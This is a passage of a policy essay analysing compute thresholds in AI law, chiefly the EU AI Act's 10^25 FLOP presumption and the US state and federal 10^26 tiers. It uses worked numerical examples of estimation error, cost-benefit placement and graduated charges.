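Some companies have made a similar case to regulators. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, supports using compute "for now" as an imperfect indicator that developers will have to track anyway. It argues that relying entirely on benchmarks (tests of what models can do) would provide too little legal certainty, because they go out of date quickly and there is no agreed standard approach. It still asks for a capability-based option alongside compute.

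### Which operations count

A compute threshold gives developers little certainty if there is no agreed way to measure compute, and Erben and colleagues found no standard method that works across different model designs and ways of training. The formula 6 × N × D covers one training run on a fixed set of text, but the EU Act counts "cumulative" computation, which its recitals extend to fine-tuning and to using models to generate synthetic training data.

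The European Commission considered a complete list of what to include impossible, because methods vary so much and change so fast. Its general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This is a standard, not a rule. The Act has an exact number, 10^25, but deciding what to compare with that number takes judgement. The Commission did add examples:

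| Computation | Treatment in the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Training that directly changes the model's parameters, including fine-tuning | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples that the developer throws away | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Need not count |
| Training another model whose weights become part of this one | Counts |
| Training a larger "teacher" model from which this one learns | Need not count |
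| Testing the finished model for dangers | Need not count |
| Failed experiments that only taught the researchers something | Need not count |

These details can decide which side of the line a model is on. Suppose that 25 billion of model A's 4.1 trillion training tokens were synthetic. Its developer had another model of the same size write 250 billion tokens, kept the best tenth and never published any of them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the developer has to add:

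2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2.5 × 10^11) = 2 × 10^23 FLOP

This raises A's total from 9.84 × 10^24 to 1.004 × 10^25, just above the threshold. If the synthetic text were publicly accessible, the developer could leave those operations out, and the same model would be below the threshold. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. That is a sensible reason, but it concerns record-keeping rather than risk.

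The experts don't always agree with the Commission about which compute to count. Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, although they acknowledge that the Act's recitals support including it. They also consider a developer that combines ten existing models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one. The Commission would count the training of all ten, for a total of 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, at 10^25 FLOP, and the combined model would not cross the threshold because the Act covers only models above that figure. They admit that a developer could exploit this method to hide compute, but they had seen no evidence of anyone doing so.

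The Commission's answer is not final either, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission itself writes that a case-by-case assessment "will always be necessary", although the threshold was supposed to spare people that sort of assessment.

### A margin wider than the gap

The European Commission lets developers choose how to estimate their training compute, provided that in their best judgement the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. Models A and B differ by 2.4 percent, so the permitted error is about twelve times that gap.

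Model B's estimate of 1.008 × 10^25 is acceptable if the true figure is between about 7.1 × 10^24 and 1.31 × 10^25. Model A's estimate of 9.84 × 10^24 is acceptable if the true figure is between about 6.9 × 10^24 and 1.28 × 10^25, which is almost the same range. An honest estimate of exactly 10^25 could come from a true total anywhere between 7 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25. For a model with 400 billion parameters, that means between 2.9 and 5.4 trillion training tokens.

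The uncertainty is easiest to see in the Commission's other method of estimation, which starts from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. Suppose B's developer trained the model for 18 days on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the number Meta used for its Llama 3.1 405B model. Each chip can perform up to 989 trillion operations per second. The total is 1.008 × 10^25 operations at 40 percent utilisation and 9.83 × 10^24 at 39 percent. A difference of one percentage point moves the model across the threshold, and Erben and colleagues put typical training utilisation between 20 and 60 percent.

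An exact token count would show that B was the larger model, but two honest developers using different methods could still report A and B in the wrong order. Rounding would also hide the difference, because the Commission asks for only two significant figures, and B's total would appear as 1.0 × 10^25, exactly the threshold.

A developer who believes that the total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP can't use the 30 percent margin of error to subtract 30 percent and avoid reporting it, and every developer has to document its assumptions. Most developers don't need a precise estimate, because a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is below the threshold and one trained with 10^26 is above it even if the estimate is off by 30 percent. Legal certainty therefore still justifies the number for nearly all developers, but not for those close to the threshold, who are the ones who complain that it is arbitrary. One of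 them could allow for the error by planning for no more than about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which would keep the true total below the threshold even if it turned out 30 percent higher than planned. For a model with 400 billion parameters, that would mean stopping at 3.2 trillion tokens instead of about 4.17 trillion.

A developer could also cross the line after release. The Commission treats later training by the same developer as part of the same model's lifecycle and expects the developer to monitor the total throughout. If A's developer had used no synthetic data, training on fewer than 67 billion more tokens would take its model past 10^25.

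### Models that someone else modifies

Many companies take an existing model and train it further for their own purposes. The EU Act doesn't specify when such a company becomes responsible for the modified model as its provider. The European Commission uses another threshold, and treats the company as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. For model A, a third is 3.28 × 10^24 FLOP.

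If the company doesn't know how much compute the original developer used and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. This is a third of 10^25 (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model is officially a systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it is not.

Under this rule, a company that modifies model B with 10^23 FLOP does not become a provider, whether or not it knows B's original total. A company that modifies model A with the same amount becomes a provider only if it doesn't know A's total, because the amount is well above the fallback figure that then applies. Oddly, the company that modifies the less regulated model then faces the stricter test, only because someone else kept A's total secret. The Commission calls the one-third figure an indicative criterion, which leaves room to correct such cases but adds uncertainty.

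The Commission chose the figure because it expects a modification of this size to change a model significantly. Pistillo and Villalobos tried to derive a comparable number for a different question, whether operations spent on fine-tuning should count towards the threshold in President Biden's executive order. The order left this unclear, so a developer could have trained a model to just below 10^26 operations, called the remaining training "fine-tuning" and possibly avoided reporting it. But counting all fine-tuning seemed impractical to them, because it was so common and usually took less than 1 percent of the original compute. They proposed counting it only when it exceeded 15 percent of that compute.

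To get this figure, they looked for the smallest increase in compute that would reliably improve a model. They estimated the random variation in loss at about 1 percent, so an improvement of 2 percent would be statistically significant. They assumed that loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.15. The increase needed is then:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is 14.4 percent, which they rounded up to 15. The calculation assumes that more compute can reduce the whole loss. But in the formula from Hoffmann's team, 1.69 of model A's loss of 1.86 would remain however long anyone trained it. By that formula, 15 percent more text of the same kind would lower A's loss by only about 0.25 percent, and a third more would lower it by about 0.5 percent. So the 15 percent figure is less well founded than the precision of 14.4 suggests, at least for models of this size. Pistillo and Villalobos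 also cite an exception in the other direction, a training method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with only 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute.

Large amounts of fine-tuning have become more common since then. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model after pre-training, to improve the model's reasoning. The three state statutes, unlike the executive order, clearly count fine-tuning.

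### Gaps in the count

Pistillo and Villalobos describe other ways to get a capable model without crossing a threshold. Saving compute is a good enough reason to use these methods, so Pistillo and Villalobos don't claim that developers use them mainly to avoid the law.

- In distillation, a new "student" model learns from the output of an existing teacher. In one set of experiments, the best students matched ordinary models while using 60 percent less compute, and the savings can reach about tenfold. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to take this saving into account when they count a student's compute.
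- In model expansion, a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it instead of starting again. This saves between 20 and 76 percent of the compute, and they propose adjusting the count for it too.
- A developer can also spend more on inference, the computation a model performs when someone uses it, by letting it work longer on each answer. Using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount can make up for roughly 100 times less training compute. They recommend that regulators consider inference as well.

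The proposals would bring the compute count closer to what models can do, but they would also make the count harder to know in advance. For example, a developer might train a student model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP. If distillation saved 60 percent of the compute, an ordinary model of the same ability would have needed 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European line. If distillation reduced the compute by a factor of ten, the ordinary model would have needed 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it. To decide which figure to use, the developer would have to train the ordinary model for comparison or rely on an official conversion factor that would be wrong for many student models. Inference compute is even harder to know in advance, because users may decide, months after training ends, how long the model works on their questions.

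The Commission has closed some of these gaps but not others. It counts the training behind any weights that a developer reuses, which covers most of the compute that developers save through model expansion. But it excludes the training of a teacher model and the inference that users pay for. These choices keep the total reasonably easy to calculate. Erben and colleagues consider it impractical to write a special rule for every technique, and warn that each definition gives developers a reason to choose designs that meet its wording but defeat its purpose.

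### Why certainty can't choose the level

The need for legal certainty alone cannot justify a particular compute threshold, because a tenfold change in the threshold alters who has to comply and which dangers go unexamined. It can justify a rule about which side of the road to drive on, since left and right work equally well as long as everyone knows which to use.

For example, the European Commission raised its lower compute threshold from 10^22 in the draft to 10^23 in the final version, though a developer can compare its training total with either figure equally easily. The Commission explained the change on other grounds. It decided that the universities and non-profit groups behind several of the models used for the draft figure were not typical of the developers it wanted to cover. It then looked at eight widely used models, most with between one and four billion parameters, and found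 training totals from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. One can dispute the choice of examples, but they do give a reason for a threshold somewhere around 10^23.

Erben and colleagues value developers' ability to estimate compute before deployment, but they still recommend raising the upper European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. They thought the lower threshold would capture too many older models that probably posed no systemic risk, and would spread regulators' attention too thinly. The US Treasury uses several thresholds in its rules on American investment in Chinese AI. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, it prohibits certain transactions involving systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or 10^24 for systems trained mainly on biological sequences, and requires notice of others above 10^23. Investors can plan around any of these thresholds, so predictability can't explain why the Treasury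 chose one for prohibition and another for notice.

Legal certainty does give regulators a reason to leave a threshold alone once they have chosen it. Erben and colleagues say a large training run takes two to four months, and a developer that planned to stay below the threshold could fairly complain if it moved during the run. Reviewing the threshold twice a year, as Erben and colleagues suggest, would avoid this problem if changes applied only to runs that started later. They also suggest a threshold that automatically stays at a tenth of the largest known training run, which would make planning harder. A developer could know its own compute exactly and still be unsure of its duties, because they would depend on what its largest competitor trained next.

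## Can a threshold be justified as the point where closer inspection begins?

Any reason for choosing one level over another has to come from the threshold's purpose, which its best-known defenders say is to decide where to start looking. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, argue that a compute threshold should serve only as an "initial filter" that picks out the few models that deserve testing and leaves the rest alone. The test results would then determine what the developer has to do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* takes the same view, but it is not independent support, since Lennart Heim co-wrote both works.

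A threshold of this kind marks where there is enough reason to inspect a model more closely, not where danger begins. It can be a sound place to start testing even if nearly every model above it turns out to be harmless. Horowitz's model that cures cancer would be tested, pass, and remain in use. The European threshold would be absurd if it meant that model B was dangerous and model A was safe, because the two differ by only 2.4 percent.

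Regulators in other fields already use thresholds to decide what to examine more closely. Heim and Koessler give the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which does a thorough ecological assessment only if the concentration of a contaminant is above a set level. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society, and this rule doesn't depend on believing that platforms become harmful at exactly that size.

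### Why count operations first?

Heim and Koessler accept that capability tests are a better guide to danger than compute. But a regulator can't test every model that someone uploads, and nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Heim and Koessler want some precautions, such as protection against theft, in place during training, so the filter has to use something the developer knows before training starts.

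Outsiders can also check compute fairly easily. A company that rents out chips can confirm how much computing a customer has used without seeing the model's design or its training data. To verify a capability test, a regulator may have to repeat it, which takes access to the model and expertise that Heim and Koessler doubted regulators had.

Their next reason is that compute is hard to manipulate. A developer could build a model that does badly on a benchmark but is still good at the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. Cutting training compute makes the model weaker unless the developer also finds better methods. This is true of large cuts, but B's developer could leave out 1 percent of the training text and hardly notice the difference. A compute threshold is therefore easy to avoid for developers just above it but hard to avoid for those far above it, who matter more.

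Using more compute also costs more, so the filter spares people with little money. Heim and Koessler estimate that the final training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, assuming that an H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, a price they call rather optimistic. Few academics or small companies can spend that much. If the threshold stays fixed, however, this advantage shrinks as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a $7 million run would cost $1.75 million a little over four years later.

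### A chain of correlations

The most important and most disputed reason is that compute is related to risk. Heim and Koessler say that more compute goes with lower loss, lower loss with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities with greater risk. They admit that none of these relationships is perfect. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, although further scaling has reversed some of those results. The relationship between capabilities and risk depends heavily on circumstances, such as how many people want to misuse a model, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope with an emergency.

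Each imperfect correlation in the chain weakens the link between compute and risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three correlations is 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, and that each quantity affects only the next one in a simple linear way. The correlation between compute and risk is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Heim and Koessler give no such figure, but they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" and expect it to become a worse one if progress comes to depend less on large training runs. Their argument doesn't settle how strong the link still is in 2026, which is an empirical question.

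They respond to this weakness by limiting what the threshold may trigger. Cruder proxies should trigger cheaper duties that are easier to lift, and better proxies can justify more expensive ones. A developer that crosses a compute threshold might have to notify a regulator, test its model and take a few precautions. It could drop the precautions if the tests showed they were unnecessary, and any further duties should depend on the test results.

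They would also keep compute out of most AI law. Discrimination in hiring depends on how an employer uses a system, and a model of any size can infringe copyright. They can largely accept Jernite's complaint that widely used small products can do harm, because they would leave those harms to other rules. A small model that could help cause a catastrophe is a harder case for them, since the filter exists to find models that could do this.

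### What a misplaced line costs

A calculation with invented figures makes the reply easier to test. Suppose that inspecting a model costs $2 million, and that finding a dangerous one in time prevents $2 billion of harm. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, inspection is worthwhile when:

p × $2 billion > $2 million

This is true when p is above 0.1 percent, or one in a thousand. Suppose also that the chance is exactly 0.1 percent for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP and that it rises in proportion to compute. The best place for the threshold is then 10^25:

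| Training compute (FLOP) | Chance of danger | Expected saving from inspection | Saving minus the $2 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.01% | $200,000 | −$1.8 million |
| 9.84 × 10^24 (model A) | 0.0984% | $1.968 million | −$32,000 |
| 1.008 × 10^25 (model B) | 0.1008% | $2.016 million | +$16,000 |
| 10^26 | 1% | $20 million | +$18 million |

Inspecting model A as well would waste $32,000, and not inspecting model B would lose $16,000. Both sums are tiny compared with the price of one inspection because the models are so alike. Even a line in the best possible place has near-identical models on either side, so a critic can be right that A and B are nearly identical without showing that the line is misplaced.

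A line at 10^26 would be a mistake if these figures were true. It would leave out models just below 10^26, and inspecting each of those would have been worth about $18 million more than it cost.

The total loss depends on how many models fall in the gap. CSIS counted about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Suppose they are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that there are as many between 1 and 2 × 10^25 as between 2 and 4 × 10^25. With the invented costs, putting the line too high would lose the following amounts on average:

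| Error in the line | Models missed | Net benefit lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 percent too high | 0.15 | $3,700 |
| 30 percent too high | 1.7 | $490,000 |
| Twice too high | 4.5 | $4 million |
| Ten times too high | 15 | $87 million |

The loss from setting a threshold too high grows much faster than the error, because a larger error misses more models and those models are also more likely to be dangerous. By this measure, the 30 percent margin that the European Commission allows in compute estimates does little harm. If every developer underestimated its compute by the full margin, the effect would be the same as raising the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25 floating-point operations.

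A line that is too low wastes less money per model than one that is too high. With the same even spread, inspecting the average model between 10^24 and 10^25 would cost about $1.2 million more than it is worth, while missing the average model between 10^25 and 10^26 would lose about $5.8 million. Setting the line ten times too low is the cheaper mistake unless the lower range has nearly five times as many models as the upper one. It may, since smaller models are more common, and counting the models in each range would show whether it does.

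These sums are totals for society, so B's developer can still object that it has to pay the $2 million. If a government paid for the inspections, most of this complaint would disappear and the best threshold would stay the same.

### How much depends on the guesses

Changing one of the invented figures changes the best threshold considerably. If finding a danger prevented $200 million of harm rather than $2 billion, inspection would be worthwhile only above a 1 percent chance of danger, and the best threshold would be 10^26. If instead inspections missed half the dangers, the best threshold would be 2 × 10^25. Inspections could realistically miss dangers, because small changes in the wording of a question can greatly change a model's answers, and Heim and Koessler point out that it is difficult to prove that a model lacks an ability.

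Nobody knows any of these figures to within a factor of ten, so two legislatures could use this method, disagree tenfold about one figure, and arrive at thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26. The calculation shows how a legislature could justify a threshold, but not that either legislature had a good reason for the one it chose.

Inspections would not settle the question quickly either. Suppose regulators tested fifteen models near the line and found no danger. The probability of that result would be 98.5 percent if each model had a 0.1 percent chance of being dangerous, and 86 percent if the chance was 1 percent. The result is likely at either rate, though the two rates imply thresholds ten times apart. Real tests are more informative because they also detect partial abilities and warning signs.

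Heim and Koessler reason from the frontier, the most advanced models of the time, rather than trying to calculate a level. In 2024 they put the frontier at 10^25 to 10^26 operations. A threshold above the frontier covers models whose abilities nobody has seen yet, and President Biden's executive order took this approach. The EU's threshold also covered models at the frontier, and developers and researchers might already see early signs of dangerous abilities in some of those. Starting at 10^24 would have given a wide margin of safety, but it would also have burdened many developers whose models later proved harmless.

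These reasons support a range, which is enough to answer the placement objection, but they go out of date. Heim and Koessler expected the threshold to rise as regulators learned which models were harmless, because it is justified by uncertainty about whether such models are dangerous. Better training methods are a reason to lower it, because they let developers reach the same abilities with less compute. The method also depends on the chance of danger rising with compute. Otherwise, a large model would be no more worth inspecting than a small one, and no compute threshold would make sense.

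### Presumption and rebuttal in the EU

The EU Act comes closest to turning this reply into law. Crossing 10^25 FLOP creates a rebuttable presumption, a legal conclusion that stands unless the affected party shows otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 52* allows the developer to argue in its notification that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk.

The European Commission puts the burden of producing evidence on the developer. In its guidelines, it asks for benchmark results, or forecasts if the model isn't finished, and strongly advises adding details such as the model's design, number of parameters and how the developer selected the data. The Commission then considers whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Before rejecting them, it has to send the developer a draft decision, allow a response and provide access to the file.

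Among other things, it weighs how far the model exceeds the threshold. The case for Model B, at 0.8 percent over, would be easier to make than the case for a model at 10^26. This partly answers the boundary objection, since a narrow crossing counts for less than a wide one, even though both trigger the same duties at first.

If the developer succeeds in its rebuttal, the heavier duties end when it learns of the decision, but it has to notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. The developer receives no compensation for the duties it has already carried out, even if its model should never have been above the line.

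The developer has to show that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, which is not quite the same as showing that the model is safe. The Act defines these capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects this level to rise over time. B's developer could therefore win by showing that B is well behind the best models of 2026. It could not win by pointing to its safeguards, because if B could help someone make a weapon but the safeguards prevented it, the Commission would say that the risk still existed and that the developer was managing it.

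The legal presumption only partly fits the idea of a first filter. In the invented example, 999 of every 1,000 models at the line are harmless, so an inspection would normally give a clean result. Under the Act, a clean result is the exception, because a model can pass every danger test and still be among the most advanced. Its developer then has to keep assessing it for as long as it is in use, rather than settling the matter with a single inspection. Continued assessment makes some sense, because developers keep training models after release and users find new uses for them.

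Developers also have to argue from forecasts rather than test results, because they submit their arguments with the notification, which often falls due before training starts. Heim and Koessler read the Act as letting a developer stop further evaluations and drop precautions once tests showed that its model posed no systemic risk. But the Act provides for later reassessment only of models that the Commission has designated, so a developer whose finished model turns out weaker than expected has no clear way to reopen the question.

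### Designation below the line

Testing can correct a filter that selects too many models, but not one that selects too few, because nobody tests the models it leaves out. Suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP on unusually dangerous data had a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, instead of the 0.01 percent that its compute suggests. With the same invented costs, the expected benefit of inspecting the model would exceed the cost by $98 million, but a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would miss it.

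The EU Act deals with such cases through designation, which requires a model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, the kinds of input and output, the results of capability tests and the number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market, whatever its compute. Model A's developer could therefore receive the heavier duties because its product was popular, even if the model's training compute had not increased.

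A developer whose model has been designated can ask the Commission to reassess it after six months, but must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The Commission can also designate a model above the threshold if the developer failed to notify the Commission. The duties then apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, and the developer risks a fine.

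The Commission can designate only models it knows about, and developers of models below the 10^25 threshold don't have to notify it. But alerts from the scientific panel, which Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes as a group of 60 independent experts, can lead to a designation. The Commission has also set up complaint and whistleblower tools. Some dangerous small models will still escape notice, particularly if their developers don't advertise what the models can do.

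### What had happened by December 2026

The heavier duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, require developers to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

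The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security and independent evaluations. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties, so the AI Office presumably has a working list of these providers. Mondaq explains that the office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient.

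As of early December 2026, no public record appears to exist of the Commission accepting a rebuttal or designating a model, and the Commission does not appear to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires. This is only weak evidence that nothing has happened, because the Commission may be handling cases confidentially. Developers also have a commercial reason not to attempt a rebuttal, since they would normally have to argue that their new model is not among the most advanced, which would contradict their marketing.

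Until the Commission issues decisions, nobody can tell how hard the presumption is to rebut in practice. If the Commission rejected every argument, the 10^25 threshold would work as a fixed rule, even though it is legally a rebuttable presumption.

### When the duties outgrow the inspection

A reason to inspect a model does not automatically justify imposing other duties on its developer, and the argument weakens quickly as those duties become more expensive. In the invented figures, if crossing the threshold cost a developer $20 million instead of $2 million and the benefits stayed the same, the duties would be worthwhile only for models with at least a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. The best threshold would then be 10^26, and imposing the duties on model B would waste about $18 million. Heim and Koessler likewise conclude, without using numbers, that stricter requirements should go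 with higher thresholds, other things being equal.

President Biden's executive order fits their argument well because it mainly required reports. They considered the EU's duties to reduce risks and protect models against theft a harder case, since those duties could go beyond scrutiny. They answered that the codes of practice, which spell out how developers can comply, should make the required measures depend on test results. That works for reducing risks, because a developer that finds little risk has little to reduce. But developers have to secure a model before they know the results, because nobody can recall a stolen model if tests later show that it is dangerous. Requiring this security temporarily, until the results are known, is easier to defend than requiring it permanently.

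SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring a developer above its thresholds to be able to shut the model down and to undergo a yearly audit, whether or not a test had found anything. Supporters could still have argued that these measures were worthwhile, but they would have needed evidence about the measures themselves as well as a reason for closer inspection.

The American state laws lack the EU's corrections. California, New York and Illinois make 10^26 operations part of the definition of a frontier model, rather than a presumption that a developer can contest. A company can't exempt a model at 1.1 × 10^26 by proving it harmless, and officials can't extend the law to a dangerous model at 9 × 10^25. This matters little for a transparency report, since letting a developer contest the duty could cost more than writing the report. It matters more for the yearly outside audits in Illinois,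 which large developers have to pay for even if the last one went well. Courts in other areas of law have also considered whether the affected party can contest a presumption.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that courts could also treat compute as an indicator of whether a developer should have foreseen harm. Using compute to help decide fault goes beyond using it as a first filter. Compute might be reasonable as one piece of evidence among several, but a threshold chosen to select models for testing would be a poor guide to blame.

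Treating a threshold as the point where closer inspection begins does not justify a ban. The proposed treaty prohibiting training above 10^24 FLOP would prevent developers from training models that might have passed inspection. Its supporters have to argue that the danger is too great, or the tests too unreliable, to allow that training.

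## Do graduated rules remove the problem?

A graduated rule increases a developer's duties in steps or continuously, instead of imposing them all at one threshold. Adam Kolber makes the general case for such rules in *Line Drawing in the Dark*. He calls a law smooth if a gradual change in the facts leads to a gradual change in the legal consequences, and bumpy if a small change in the facts sometimes makes a dramatic difference and sometimes makes none.

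One of his examples comes from accident law. Suppose a careless driver causes a pedestrian $100,000 of harm, and the pedestrian was 1 percent to blame. Under the old American rule of contributory negligence, the pedestrian got nothing. Most states now use some form of comparative negligence, and in its pure form the pedestrian gets $99,000. Some states use a partial form, in which a pedestrian who was 49 percent to blame gets $51,000 and one who was 51 percent to blame gets nothing.

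Blame and harm usually come in degrees, so Kolber thinks that legal consequences often should too. Eisenberg, in *Discontinuities in Criminal Law*, observes that proportionality seems to require smooth punishments, although criminal law is full of jumps. A jump also makes mistakes about where the line falls more serious. Kolber describes a man who offered to trade an automatic weapon for cocaine. The US Supreme Court decided that this counted as "using" a firearm in a drug crime, which carried a minimum of thirty years in prison. If the court had drawn the line slightly differently, he would have faced a far lighter sentence.

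A smooth law can be precise, as an income tax schedule can be. *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (Kolber, 2016) treats the choice between smooth and bumpy laws as separate from the choice between rules and standards. SB 1047's "unreasonable risk" standard was vague but would still have led to an all-or-nothing ban.

### Three ways to charge $5 million

Economists use the word notch for a point at which a tiny change in a measured quantity causes a jump in what someone owes. The European threshold is a notch for models A and B. Suppose that the duties there cost $5 million, an invented figure, and compare a single line with two graduated rules that also reach $5 million at 10^26 FLOP:

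| Rule | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One $5 million duty at 10^25 | $0 | $5 million | $5 million |
| Three equal steps at 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 | $1.67 million | $3.33 million | $1.67 million |
| An even rise of $2.5 million per tenfold increase, starting at 10^24 | $2.48 million | $2.51 million | $26,000 |

The last rule uses a logarithm, because each tenfold increase in compute (C) adds the same amount:

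charge = $2.5 million × log10(C / 10^24)

This almost satisfies the boundary objection. Going from 10^24 to 10^26 takes about 191 increases of 2.4 percent, and each adds roughly $26,000 to the charge. The charge rises from nothing for the small model at the start to $5 million for the large one at the end, and no two neighbouring models are treated very differently.

A graduated charge does less to answer the placement objection. Legislators now have to choose where the charge starts, how steeply it rises and where it stops rising, and could get each wrong. Suppose there are ten models in every tenfold range of compute, and the right rule would start at ten times as much compute. The single line at 10^25 then overcharges ten models by $5 million each, or $50 million in total. The evenly rising charge overcharges the same ten by $2.5 million each and another twenty by an average of $1.25 million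 each, also $50 million in total.

So the smooth rule spreads the same total error over more developers. That helps if a large overcharge does disproportionate damage, for example by driving a small company out of business, but it helps little if every developer can easily afford the $5 million.

Graduated rules may even strengthen the objection that compute is a crude proxy for risk. Chinchilla and Gopher used the same amount of compute, so the charge would be the same for both despite their different abilities. A threshold used as a first filter only needs compute to separate models roughly at one point, whereas a smooth charge based on risk makes the much stronger assumption that more compute means more risk all the way from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP.

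### The tiers in AI laws

No AI law yet uses a continuous schedule, but several have tiers. The EU has two compute thresholds, 10^23 for general-purpose models and 10^25 for systemic-risk models, and only the higher one separates models A and B.

The American state laws set a single compute threshold, 10^26, and then divide the developers above it by company size. In California, the requirements for the lower tier are very light. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of a late version of the bill, lists what a smaller frontier developer must publish about a new model: its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, plus the developer's website and a way to contact the developer. The developer can include all this in the model card, the description that companies often publish with a new model anyway. The developer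 must also report critical safety incidents.

Developers with revenue above $500 million have to add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models internally. An earlier version set the revenue threshold at $100 million and required independent audits from 2030, but legislators raised the threshold and dropped the audits to meet opponents' objections. Illinois's SB 315 does require a yearly outside audit, but only of large developers.

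A Utah bill, HB 286, had a similar design. It set a threshold of 10^26 operations and placed the heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. It died in the state senate in 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The most elaborate tiers are in the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the US House in July 2026. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers, each of which includes the duties of the tiers below it:

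| Tier | Who is in it | Duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports and reports of critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | A published safety framework, a yearly independent audit, registration and reports of catastrophic risk |
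| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over 36 months | Ongoing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says the outside organisation would report its findings to the developer and the government every six months. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, puts about five companies in the top tier. It also welcomes the lack of a minimum revenue in the lowest tier, because an earlier draft would have let a wealthy laboratory with no revenue train frontier models without any of these duties.

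These tiers make the law smoother across companies, but not for any one company as its models grow. A company with $6 billion in revenue and $12 billion in AI spending over 36 months has none of the duties in the table while its largest model is at 9.84 × 10^25 operations. If it trains a model with 1.008 × 10^26, it has all of them. The two models differ in compute by 2.4 percent, as A and B do. Only a developer with little revenue or spending would have a small jump in duties at that point.

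Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2* reports an early objection that the regulator could move the bill's thresholds. According to Trahan's summary, the responsible Commerce Department official could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. Raising a threshold would reduce the number of developers in a tier, so the official could not use this power to extend the heaviest duties to smaller companies.

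The bill was not law in early December 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that its sponsors were rewriting it. The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own duties on audits, transparency and incident reports. According to a summary that Trahan released on 19 November, the revised bill would let more protective state laws stand, but the sponsors had not released its full text. If the bill does not pass before the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

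### Do people stop just short of a notch?

The best evidence that notches change behaviour comes from taxes. In *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, Kleven and Waseem (2012) studied Pakistani tax records, where a person's total income tax jumped at certain income levels. Far more taxpayers than expected reported incomes just below these levels, which economists call bunching, and there were gaps just above them.

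An invented example shows why people avoid earning slightly more than a tax threshold. Suppose a person pays 5 percent tax on an income of up to 500,000 rupees, but 7.5 percent on the whole income if it is any higher. Someone who earns 500,000 keeps 475,000, while someone who earns 510,000 keeps only 471,750. Anyone who earns between 500,000 and about 513,500 would keep more by earning exactly 500,000.

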